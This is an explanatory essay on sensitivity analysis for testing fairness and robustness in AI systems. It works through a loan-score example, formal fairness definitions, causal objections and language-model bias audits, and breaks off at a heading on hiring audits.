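# Sensitivity analysis as a test of fairness and robustness in AI systems

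## What changing an input can reveal about a model

Sensitivity analysis is a way of studying a model by changing its inputs and recording how the output changes. In AI, it is used mainly to test whether a system treats people differently because of who they are, and whether changes that should not matter, such as a spelling mistake, affect its answers. Anyone who can submit inputs and read outputs can use the method without seeing inside the system, which is much of its appeal to outside auditors.

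The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, includes the fairness version of sensitivity analysis in a public catalogue of techniques. According to the Institute's *Project Information*, the catalogue extends a platform for assurance, which means giving others justified, evidence-based confidence that a system meets a stated requirement. The catalogue entry, *Sensitivity Analysis for Fairness*, describes a test in which the tester changes a protected attribute or a proxy for one, holds everything else constant, and measures the difference in the model's prediction. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which unequal treatment is usually unlawful or thought unfair. A proxy is a feature, such as a postcode or a college, that carries information about a protected attribute. In one of the Institute's examples, the tester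 changes only the applicant's zip code in a lending model and checks whether the decision changes.

### A loan score

For this kind of test a model is simply a function, a rule that turns inputs into an output. Suppose a lender computes

score = 40 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 8 × missed payments − 6 if the applicant lives in district A

and approves anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant with an income of 60 and one missed payment scores 56 in district A and 62 outside it. The two applications form a matched pair, meaning two inputs that are identical except for the one feature under test. Moving the applicant across the district line is the perturbation, a deliberate change to an input, made to see how the output responds. Here it turns a refusal into an approval, and since nothing else differs between the two files, the district must be the reason.

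With no missed payments, the same applicant scores 64 in district A and 70 outside it. The scores differ by the same 6 points, but the lender approves both applications.

| Missed payments (income 60) | Score outside district A | Score in district A | Does the decision flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 64 | No, both approved |
| 1 | 62 | 56 | Yes |
| 2 | 54 | 48 | No, both refused |

A tester can therefore report either the size of the score change, which is always 6 here, or the flip rate, which is the share of matched pairs in which the decision changes. The flip rate depends on how many people score near the approval mark. Under this formula, living in district A changes the decision for anyone whose score elsewhere would be at least 60 but below 66. If 12 of every 100 applicants fall in that band, the flip rate is 12%. If the lender lowers the mark to 50, the penalty for living in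 district A is still 6 points, but the band covers different people. The applicant with scores of 56 and 62 no longer counts as a flip, because both scores are now high enough for approval.

The result can also depend on which applicants are tested. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) proposed measuring discrimination by software as the share of inputs whose output changes. They pointed out that a bank may care only about applicants who resemble its customers, and that the share for this group can differ from the share for all possible applicants.

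Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, had to choose between the two measures, flip rate and average shift. They asked GPT-5.2 and three other language models to divide priority for a medical resource between two patients, as a probability for each, and then asked again with one added sentence of social information about the pair. They counted a flip when the second patient's probability rose from 0.5 or below to above 0.5. They judged flip rates easier to read but sensitive to the threshold, and they planned their sample of 20 runs per condition around the average shift because a precise flip rate would have required too many runs to be practical. However, opposite changes cancel out in the average shift, so a gain of 6 points for one person and a loss of 6 for another average to zero. It seems sensible to publish both measures, as *Counterfactual Bias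 Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) does for software that ranks job candidates, reporting the mean change in a candidate's score alongside the share of candidates who enter or leave the shortlist.

A simpler check would be to compare approval rates in district A with those elsewhere. This is a group outcome test, which compares real decisions or errors across groups without changing any input. Galhotra and colleagues show how such a test can miss unequal treatment. In their example, a bank's software approves a random 30% of one group and the 30% with the most savings in the other. The approval rates are equal, but savings determine approval in only one group. Matched pairs would reveal this difference. They would also reveal when software favours a group in some cases and penalises it in others, even if the two effects cancel in the average.

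### Changing several features together

An applicant with an income of 60, a clean record and an address outside district A scores 70, and the lender approves. Moving into district A alone lowers the score to 64, and missing one payment alone lowers it to 62. The lender still approves in either case. Both changes together lower the score to 56, and the lender refuses. A tester who changed one feature at a time would conclude that neither affects the decision for this applicant.

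The score in this example is a plain sum, so the interaction comes entirely from the cut-off at 60. In more complicated models, features also interact within the score. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) complain in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* that one-at-a-time methods still dominate practically every discipline, and that in planning problems these methods miss factors that alter the best solution only when changed together. The Alan Turing Institute identifies the same limitation for fairness, because some discrimination appears only under particular combinations of features. With many inputs, one-at-a-time tests also cover only a small part of the possible combinations.

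Tests that change one feature at a time remain popular because their results are easy to interpret. When two features change at once and the decision flips, the tester cannot tell which change caused it. The tester can find out with a factorial design, common in experimental science since the 1950s, by running every combination of feature values. Two features with two values each require four runs, and each additional two-valued feature doubles the number.

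### Features that should matter and features that should not

Whether a change in the output is a fault depends on which input changed. A credit model should ignore sex but respond to missed payments, so a tester has to state an expectation before running any test. An invariance test checks that the output stays the same when a feature changes. A dependence test checks that the output changes, and usually that it moves in the right direction. The loan formula passes a dependence test on missed payments, each of which lowers the score by 8 points. It also passes an invariance test on ethnicity, because it doesn't use ethnicity. But if most members of one ethnic group live in district A, the 6-point penalty falls mainly on them, and a tester who changed only ethnicity would not detect this. That is why the Turing Institute includes proxies in its description and warns that finding them takes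 knowledge of the field.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed both kinds of test from software engineering and applied them to programs that process language. The programs included commercial sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Swapping two neighbouring letters in tweets to airlines changed the answer of Google's classifier in 10.2% of cases, and replacing one person's name with another changed it in 15.1%. Adding plainly hostile phrases to the tweets should never make the sentiment more positive, but the score rose by more than the allowed 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. The figures are for 2019 systems and are of historical interest only.

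Swapping letters to imitate a typing error tests robustness. Ribeiro and colleagues classed swapping names as a test of how a model handles named entities, but fairness audits make the same edit and calculate the results in the same way. Fairness and robustness tests differ in why the output should not change. A typing error carries no information relevant to the prediction, whereas a person's sex may well help to predict something a lender cares about, and the objection to using it is legal or moral.

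Invariance is also easy to achieve. A program that refuses every applicant has a flip rate of zero on every feature. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which applies these tests to language models, explains that they check the relation between two outputs, not whether either is correct. A model that gives two patients the same wrong diagnosis therefore passes. Some formal definitions still equate fairness with an unchanged output, but critics dispute this on causal grounds.

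### Engineering origins and a crowded name

Tarantola and colleagues trace the engineering tradition of sensitivity analysis to Karl Pearson's statistics of 1905 and Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. Military planning in the Second World War spurred its development. From the 1980s, computers allowed modellers to draw random values for all the inputs at once and run the model on each combination. In 1993 the mathematician Ilya Sobol' published a method that divides the variance of the output among the inputs and their interactions. Modellers have used such tools to study nuclear waste and the environment, usually to learn which of many uncertain inputs contributes most to the uncertainty of the output. A fairness test is narrower, since it checks whether one feature, chosen in advance, has an effect it should not have.

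In medical statistics, "sensitivity analysis" has another meaning, a test of how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions. *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* (Morris, Kahan and White, 2014) describes repeating the analysis of a trial under different assumptions, for instance about missing data, to see whether the result holds. *The estimands framework*, a primer on trial guidelines, adds that the repeated analysis must address the same question as the main analysis, or the comparison is meaningless.

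Fairness research also uses the term this way. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) examined how much the verdicts of common measures of equality between groups would change if the underlying data contained measurement errors and similar biases. Across 14 standard datasets, even minor biases could change the verdicts. This tests a fairness claim without changing any applicant's file. The Turing Institute's catalogue nonetheless lists the paper as a resource for the perturbation technique, which shows that it is easy to confuse the two techniques.

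Doctors and machine-learning engineers also use "sensitivity" in a sense unrelated to changing inputs, to mean a test's true-positive rate. For a disease test, this is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags.

### Matched job applications

Social scientists separately developed much the same procedure to test whether employers discriminate. They sent out applications from invented candidates who differed in race and compared the replies. British researchers were doing this by 1970. Elsewhere, researchers sent pairs of trained actors to interviews. Critics objected that no two actors are alike in everything except race, and that actors who know a study's purpose may influence its result.

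Applicants who exist only on paper avoid both problems. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002, for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. For most ads they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé to receive distinctively African-American names, and gave the other two distinctively White names. They drew the names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not see them as African-American names, even though the birth records indicated that they were.

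In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, 9.65% of 2,435 résumés with White names received an invitation to interview, compared with 6.45% of 2,435 résumés with African-American names. The difference of 3.2 percentage points amounts to 50% more callbacks for White names, about the same gain as from eight extra years of experience. The researchers also, in effect, ran a dependence test on each group. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The benefit of a stronger résumé depended on race, which swapping the names on a single résumé would not have revealed.

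Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits of their study. It measured callbacks rather than job offers, newspaper ads are only one way of finding work, and some employers may not have noticed the names or inferred race from them. The study also couldn't use true matched pairs, because sending an employer the same résumé under two names would have revealed the experiment, so it relied on random assignment across many ads. With software, a tester can submit the same file under each name, as often as the budget allows.

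### Language models and repeated runs

The name on a résumé is a cue, a detail in a text that signals a person's group. A dialect or an explicit statement can also be a cue. Audits of language models have adopted the use of names as cues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) credits its name-based design to labour economics and uses two names per group, so that an effect specific to one name is not mistaken for an effect of race or sex.

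With a chatbot, the cue can describe either the user or someone the user asks it to judge. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) distinguish third-person fairness, which is fairness to the people being judged, from first-person fairness, which is fairness to the user. Third-person fairness applies when a recruiter has a model rank applicants, and first-person fairness when an applicant asks for help with a résumé. In the second case, the cue may be only the user name that the chatbot has stored. They argue that the usual tests of fairness developed around institutional decisions, while people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

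The loan formula gives the same file the same score every time, but a language model normally picks each next word by a weighted draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This complicates testing. If the model advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor, another run might reverse the advice.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable one. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why answers vary even then. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum, and occasionally a different word. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models,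 reports that in the lab's demonstration, 1,000 runs at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions, but all 1,000 were identical once the calculation no longer depended on batch size. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that some reasoning models don't allow temperature 0.

A language model's decisions can vary enough between identical runs to spoil an audit. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model take 16 invented patient cases from triage to prescription ten times each, with nothing changed. On average, its decisions differed between any two runs of a case 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs, where the model had no criteria to apply. Across six models, the averages ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. An auditor who changed the patient's race and saw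 8% of decisions flip would have learned very little. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, therefore ran 500 cases twice without changing them to measure this variation.

Comparing the flip rate with the noise does not settle the matter, for a reason that Bellibatlu and colleagues work out exactly. Suppose the model approves an applicant with probability *p* under one name and *q* under another. Two runs under the first name disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs under the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run under each name gives a flip with probability

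*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = the average of those two rates + (*p* − *q*)²

Changing the name raises the expected flip rate by only the square of the difference between *p* and *q*, the chances of approval under the two names. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, noise alone produces an average flip rate of 49%, and changing the name raises the expected rate to 50%. A ten-point difference in someone's chance of approval adds only one point to the flip rate, which is too little to detect in a modest sample. A flip rate no higher than the noise is therefore not evidence that the name has no effect.

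The direction of the flips is more informative than their number. Under pure noise, flips should favour each name about equally often, so the tester counts those favouring each name separately and checks for an imbalance. Effects that run in opposite directions for different applicants can still cancel out, and detecting them requires running each case repeatedly. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the same kind of count with human employers. About 88% of ads brought equal treatment, mostly because no applicant got a call. Of the rest, 111 favoured White names and 46 favoured African-American names.

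## Fairness defined as unchanged output, and the causal objections

Even after a tester has ruled out noise, whether an unchanged output shows that a system is fair depends on the definition of fairness. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which differ in what else they allow to change along with a person's group. The same loan formula can be fair under one definition and unfair under another.

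### Changing the attribute and nothing else

The simplest definition matches the test with matched pairs. Write *a* for the protected attribute, *x* for everything else in the file and *f* for the model. The model is fair if

*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a*′) for every *x* and every pair of values *a* and *a*′.

Under this definition, a model is fair if editing the protected attribute in a file never changes the output. A model that doesn't receive the attribute meets this definition automatically. Leaving the attribute out is known as "fairness through unawareness". Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) object in *Counterfactual Fairness* that the remaining features can carry the same information.

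In the lender's formula, the district can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Suppose applicants come from two ethnic groups with the same incomes and payment records, but 80% of the first group and 20% of the second live in district A. The 6-point deduction for living there lowers the first group's average score by 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points and the second group's by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, a gap of 3.6 points. If the lender raised the deduction to 60 points, the gap would grow to 36, but flipping an applicant's ethnicity would still not change the score.

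Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call such a feature a redundant encoding of group membership. In redlining, a well-known form of this, lenders deny services to certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues doubt that deleting fields helps much when a company holds years of someone's online activity. They argue that deleting the sex and "interested in" entries from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, because an informal study was able to predict this from the preferences of his male friends.

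### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, an idea now known as individual fairness. Formally,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every two people *x* and *y*.

Here *d* measures how different two people are with respect to the task, on a scale from 0 to 1 in the basic version. *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities of the possible outcomes for person *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets are. For a decision to approve or refuse, *D* is the difference between two people's chances of approval. If *d* is 0.05 for two applicants, their chances may differ by at most 5 percentage points. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz condition.

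A hard cut-off usually violates this condition. If the cut-off is 60, applicants who score 59.9 and 60 have approval chances of 0% and 100%, which the condition allows only if the two are as different as people can be. Dwork and colleagues therefore make the classifier's decisions partly random. Giving everyone the same chance would always satisfy the condition, so they look for the classifier that satisfies it with the smallest loss to the lender.

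The result then depends mostly on the choice of *d*. If *d* is zero for two files that differ only in ethnicity, the condition includes the flip test. If *d* is also zero for files that differ only in district, the lender fails, because two applicants with the same record can get different decisions in different districts. But if *d* counts district as a real sign of creditworthiness, the condition allows some difference in treatment.

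Dwork and colleagues showed that the largest gap in approval rates a given *d* allows between two groups equals the "earthmover distance" between them. This is the least total movement, measured by *d*, that would make one group's make-up match the other's. In the loan example, 60% of the first group would have to move out of district A. If *d* sets a distance of 0.1 between people who differ only in district, the distance between the groups is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and approval rates may differ by up to 6 percentage points.

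Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could supply it. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) raises the practical problem that checking one input may require comparing it with every other possible input. Matched pairs are a small sample of those comparisons and take little computation to check.

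### Following the change through its consequences

A flip test changes a person's group but keeps her address, even though she might have lived somewhere else if she had belonged to the other group. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes a similar point about a man with a 60% chance of getting a loan. Changing only his gender in the data doesn't show what his chance would have been as a woman, because gender also influences his other features.

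Kusner and colleagues built this into a definition. A predictor *Ŷ* has counterfactual fairness if, for a person with features *x* from group *a*,

P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a′</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every output *y* and every other group *a*′. The subscript *A←a′* means "if the person's group had been *a*′", and *U* stands for background factors that nobody has observed. In words, given what we know about this person, each output is as likely as it would have been had she belonged to another group, once every consequence of that difference has taken effect.

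To calculate this, someone has to supply a causal model: a graph whose arrows show what affects what, with an equation for each variable that has arrows leading into it. A graph for the lender might be

ethnicity → district → score, with further arrows from background factors to district, and from income and missed payments to score.

Suppose each applicant has a number *U*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that sums up everything besides ethnicity that affects where they live. Members of the first group live in district A if *U* is below 0.8, and members of the second if it is below 0.2, which reproduces the 80% and 20% shares. A woman from the first group lives in district A and has an income of 60 and one missed payment. She scores 56, and the lender refuses her.

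1. **Inference.** Use what is known about her to narrow down the background factors. She lives in district A, so her *U* lies somewhere between 0 and 0.8.
2. **Intervention.** Change her ethnicity in the model and leave *U* alone. She would now live in district A only if *U* were below 0.2.
3. **Prediction.** Work out the consequences. A quarter of the range from 0 to 0.8 lies below 0.2, so she would have a 25% chance of living in district A and a 75% chance of living elsewhere, where she would score 62 and get the loan.

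Her chance of approval would have been 75% instead of zero, so the formula is not counterfactually fair.

| Definition | What the comparison changes | Verdict on the loan formula |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance to flipping the attribute | Ethnicity alone | Passes |
| Individual fairness | Any two people, compared by *d* | Fails if *d* ignores district |
| Counterfactual fairness | Ethnicity and everything it affects | Fails |
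| Equal group averages | Nothing | Fails, with a gap of 3.6 points |

A model can also fail the flip test and still be counterfactually fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals aggressiveness, plus 1 for members of that race. An insurer that subtracts the 1 for those drivers recovers their aggressiveness and charges nobody for their race. But if a tester flips race in the file and leaves the car unchanged, the price changes and the insurer appears to discriminate. An insurer that ignores race and prices on the car alone passes the flip test but overcharges members of the race that prefers red cars.

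Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect. In the loan example, dropping the district would be enough. Real datasets often contain few such features, so the developer has to estimate the background factors and predict from those.

Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The typical error was 0.873 for a model using all of these, 0.894 for one without race and sex, and 0.929 and 0.918 for two counterfactually fair versions. The model without race and sex passes any flip test on them because they aren't among its inputs. But its predictions shifted when the researchers simulated students with a different race, though less than the full model's did. Simulating a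 different sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak effect on grades and exam scores in their causal model.

That simulation assumed that their causal model was true, and Kusner and colleagues admit that such assumptions are generally impossible to verify, even with experiments on every variable. The loan example shows why. Suppose members of the second group live in district A if *U* is *above* 0.8, which is still 20% of them, so the data look the same. The woman whom the lender refused has a *U* below 0.8, so she would have lived elsewhere, and her chance of approval would have been 100% rather than 75%. But the fifth of her group who live outside district A would have lived inside it and lost 6 points. The average gap is 3.6 points under both rules, and nobody can observe the same person as a member of both groups to see which rule is right.

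An experiment could check a weaker requirement, that the average effect be zero, but Kusner and colleagues reject it because opposite effects cancel out.

### Measuring influence by shares of variance

The flip test gives ethnicity no influence on the loan score, and the group averages give it some. Sobol's method of dividing up the variance of the output can show both results at once. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, applied it to fairness. The basic Sobol index of an attribute *S* is

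Var(E[*f* | *S*]) / Var(*f*),

the variance of the group averages divided by the variance of all the scores. It is zero when every group has the same average score.

Suppose the two ethnic groups are equal in size and all applicants have the same income and payment record. The half who live in district A score 6 points less than the rest, so the variance of the scores is 9. The group averages lie 1.8 points on either side of the overall mean, so their variance is 3.24. The index for ethnicity is 3.24 / 9 = 0.36.

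Sobol's original method assumes that the inputs are independent, but ethnicity and district are related. Bénesse and colleagues therefore add a second set of indices that leave out whatever an attribute shares with other features. For ethnicity this index is 0, because ethnicity makes no difference to the score once the district is known. Together, the indices of 0.36 and 0 mean that all of ethnicity's influence on the score passes through other features, which Bénesse and colleagues call a "bouncing" effect.

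They used a related index that compares whole distributions and found such an effect for sex in a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, which covers 48,842 people. They concluded that removing sex from the data would not make the predictor fair. They also treat these indices as evidence about causes, but that works only if nothing else in the graph affects the protected attribute.

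Variance indices also cover interactions that single flips can miss. Suppose a lender penalises only women from one ethnic group, and an auditor starts with files from men of the other group. Changing only the sex or only the ethnicity has no effect. If all four combinations of sex and ethnicity are equally common, the penalty's variance splits equally among sex, ethnicity and their interaction. An attribute's total index includes its interactions, so here it is two thirds for each attribute. An attribute with a total index of zero has no effect, either on its own or through interactions.

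Bénesse and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the output is the product of two independent attributes. If each attribute is +1 or −1 equally often, both have a basic index of zero, although together they determine the output completely. A flip rate would detect this dependence because every flip changes the output, but the average shift would be zero.

### The objection that groups cannot be flipped

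A flip test on race seems to assume that a person's race can change while the rest of the person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this assumption makes no sense for race as it exists in the United States.

Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, asks how a researcher would give a Black and a white job candidate equal schooling. If the researcher lists a high school diploma for both, an employer may still read it differently depending on who holds it, because of the history of segregation and neglect of Black schools. If the diploma is from a mostly white school, the employer might make other assumptions about the Black candidate, and integrated schools may be rare in the candidates' city. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that candidates with the same credentials are still not identical, because race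 affects what the credentials mean. If a researcher somehow cancelled all these associations, the experiment would only measure dislike of physical features such as skin colour, which in Kohler-Hausmann's view misses what makes racial discrimination a public wrong.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument against causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, meaning that each arrow is a separate mechanism that one could change without affecting the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails when a supposed effect is part of what the category is. They use religion as an analogy. Sunday Mass is arguably part of what Catholicism is, rather than an effect of being Catholic. Yet a modular graph implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple without changing the meaning of "Catholic"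 or its other effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but women applied more often to competitive departments, and the gap vanished within departments. The usual causal analysis treats the choice of department as an effect of sex, and asks whether sex still affects admission when the department is held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially. They see little reason to judge whether real admissions are discriminatory by what would happen in an imaginary world without that association.

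They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. Doing so may be irrational or unkind, but it isn't the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because no social arrangements depend on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics, the category would gain a social meaning and rejecting them would become more serious. A causal graph that represents sex only as a node labeled "sex" leaves out the social facts that make sex discrimination worse than earlobe discrimination.

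In the loan example, living in district A may be part of what it means to belong to the first group in that town. If so, it is unclear where the refused applicant "would have lived" as a member of the second group, and the 75% may not measure anything real. Some researchers try to avoid the problem by deciding which paths through the graph are unfair and counting only those. Phenomenal World (2019) describes this as a broader view of discrimination that still treats race as something that can be switched on and off at the top of a diagram.

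### Replies to the objection

Kusner and colleagues had already replied briefly in 2017. They treat changing someone's race in a model as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. For example, they regard swapping names on job applications as changing one aspect of race, which is how others perceive it.

Some statisticians go further and say that the cause in such experiments is the decision-maker's perception of race, not race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference, and note that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with one legal form of discrimination. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, doubts that perception can simply replace race in a causal model. Earlier discrimination may have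 denied a candidate the chance to gain qualifications, and the hiring employer's perception of the candidate's race did not cause that.

Weinberger, a philosopher, makes the narrower claim that Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment can show that employers respond to a signal of race, without anyone having to say what the candidate would have been like as a person of another race. The signal they changed was the name on the résumé, which was informative only because employers took it as a reliable sign of race. The experiment assigned names at random, which broke the usual link between a person's race and their name, but employers still read the name as if the link held. The inference depends on a good argument that the names differ in what they convey about race and not about something else. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question.

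I think this reply works for name swaps, but it doesn't address the lender's district penalty. Weinberger limits the reply to cases where a person or institution detects someone's race, and says that proxies such as redlined districts raise harder questions.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, defend the stronger claim that race itself can be a cause. They describe a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because the object is red. Redness is still a cause even though nobody can turn a red object blue without also changing its shade. In the same way, they treat race as a higher-level description of many social and natural features. Changing race always means changing some of those features, which they accept as long as the researcher states which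 ones.

Even with that condition, much of the original dispute remains. Mossé and colleagues accept that researchers who disagree about which features make up race can reach different verdicts on the same decision. Their framework makes these choices explicit so others can challenge them on moral or factual grounds. The features may also have different effects, in which case "the effect of race" is ambiguous. For example, an audit that varied only names would not show how changing the dialect would affect the output.

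Kohler-Hausmann still calls audits important and valuable, and she accepts their results as evidence of discrimination. In her account, they are evidence because most people think candidates who present themselves in the same way ought to get the same response, not because the researcher has isolated race.

For software, I think the objection applies more strongly to counterfactual fairness than to the flip test. An input is only a representation of a person, as *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* points out, so a tester can edit one field and observe whether the program's output changes. The difficulty begins when the tester infers how the system would have treated this person as a member of another group. Counterfactual fairness requires that inference, because someone has to write an equation for how ethnicity affects address.

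### When the data are wrong

Comparing outcomes across groups needs no imaginary people, but it does need accurate records. Fawkes and colleagues studied three kinds of error:

- The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the real one, as when a company uses performance reviews, which may themselves be biased, to represent the quality of its employees.
- The data may cover only some of the relevant people. A bank knows who repaid only among those to whom it lent.
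- The organisation's other policies may affect the outcome. If a bank charges one group higher interest, more of that group may default.

Of the 14 datasets, 69% had the first problem and 85% had each of the other two. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three.

For each fairness measure, Fawkes and colleagues drew a causal graph of the error, limited the error's size, and computed the highest and lowest values the measure could take in any causal model consistent with the data. The same reasoning applies to the refused loan applicant. Under every rule that fits the 80% and 20% approval rates, her chance of approval had she been in the second group is between 75% and 100%.

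When an outcome is rare, a few wrong records can greatly distort a model's measured error rate. Suppose a bank's files show 100 defaulters among 1,000 people in each of two groups, and its model would have approved 10 of the 100 in each group. The error rate among defaulters appears to be 10% for both. Now suppose that 50 people in the first group, or 5% of its records, are listed as having repaid but actually defaulted, and that the model would approve all 50. The first group then has 150 defaulters, of whom the model would approve 60, so its true error rate is 40%, compared with 10% for the second group.

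Fawkes and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a model on the income dataset that Bénesse and colleagues used. The model was trained to satisfy equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of outcomes were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing from the data, the gap in error rates could be as large as the measure allows. This is a worst case, not an estimate, and knowing more about the errors would narrow the range. Fawkes and colleagues warn, however, that unrealistic assumptions can also narrow it and give false reassurance.

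Demographic parity, the simplest measure, was the most robust. It compares only how often each group gets a positive decision, so it does not use recorded outcomes. Predictive parity, which checks whether positive predictions are right equally often in each group, was the least robust. A flip test, like demographic parity, does not use recorded outcomes, so wrong labels cannot distort its result. But a model that learned from biased performance reviews can reproduce their bias through features other than the one flipped and still pass.

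Counterfactual fairness is also vulnerable to unmeasured confounding, where a hidden factor affects both the protected attribute and another feature. People inherit their ethnicity, and often their neighbourhood, from their parents. If family history fully explains why the first group lives in district A, changing only the applicant's own ethnicity would not change her address. The loan formula would then count as counterfactually fair, even though the 3.6-point gap would remain.

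Kusner and colleagues would reply that the protected attributes should also include the parents' race. That works if someone thinks of the parents and has data on them. For hidden factors in general, they suggest requiring approximate fairness under several rival causal models at once, or calculating limits on how much a hidden factor could contribute. Someone must still choose which models to consider or how strong a hidden factor might be.

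## Experiments on decisions about other people: hiring, lending and medicine

Experiments on a language model don't require the equations that counterfactual fairness does. If the tester changes only one cue in a prompt about an applicant or patient, any consistent difference in the answers beyond the variation between repeated runs must be caused by that cue. This finding applies only to the prompts tested, since the model might react differently to a longer file or another question. The answers might also be bad both with and without the cue. Studies so far disagree on how large the effect is and whom it favours.

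### Seventy kinds of decision

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. Newer models replaced it long ago, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later audits reused the method and the prompts.

Researchers had a language model draft yes-or-no questions on 96 topics and kept 70. In each, a "yes" was good for the person described. The topics ranged from parole to a figure skating competition, and eleven were about finance, mostly loans, mortgages and other credit. In one hiring question, a firm must decide whether to offer a job to an accountant with excellent references but little experience. The researchers filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 prompts. In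 a second set, they stated the age but used a name to suggest race and gender.

Tamkin and colleagues recorded the probability *p* that the model assigned to "yes", rather than its answer, and converted it to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A group's "discrimination score" is, in effect, its average log-odds minus that of a reference person, a 60-year-old white man. A score of zero means no difference. A score of +1 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 73% but a 90% chance to only 96%, so the same score can mean very different gaps in approval rates. The researchers chose this scale because a plain difference in probabilities hides favouritism when nearly everyone gets a "yes" anyway.

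When the questions stated race and gender, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over white men, and it disfavoured people over 60. When race and gender were only suggested by names, their effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was not statistically significant. The effects kept the same direction when the researchers rewrote the questions in six other styles, though emotional wording made them larger and a formal list of facts made them smaller. Researchers later re-analysed these scenarios to see how much of the shift any rewording would have produced.

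The effect was also easy to reduce. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or that it should ignore the demographic details, cut the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones, so the instructions largely preserved their overall pattern. Tamkin and colleagues didn't know why the model favoured these groups. They suggested that the people who rated its answers during training might have had unusual preferences, or that training meant to counter racism and sexism might have overcorrected. They also warned that they had described each candidate in only a paragraph, while real candidates come with résumés and medical records.

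### Hiring audits that point in opposite directions

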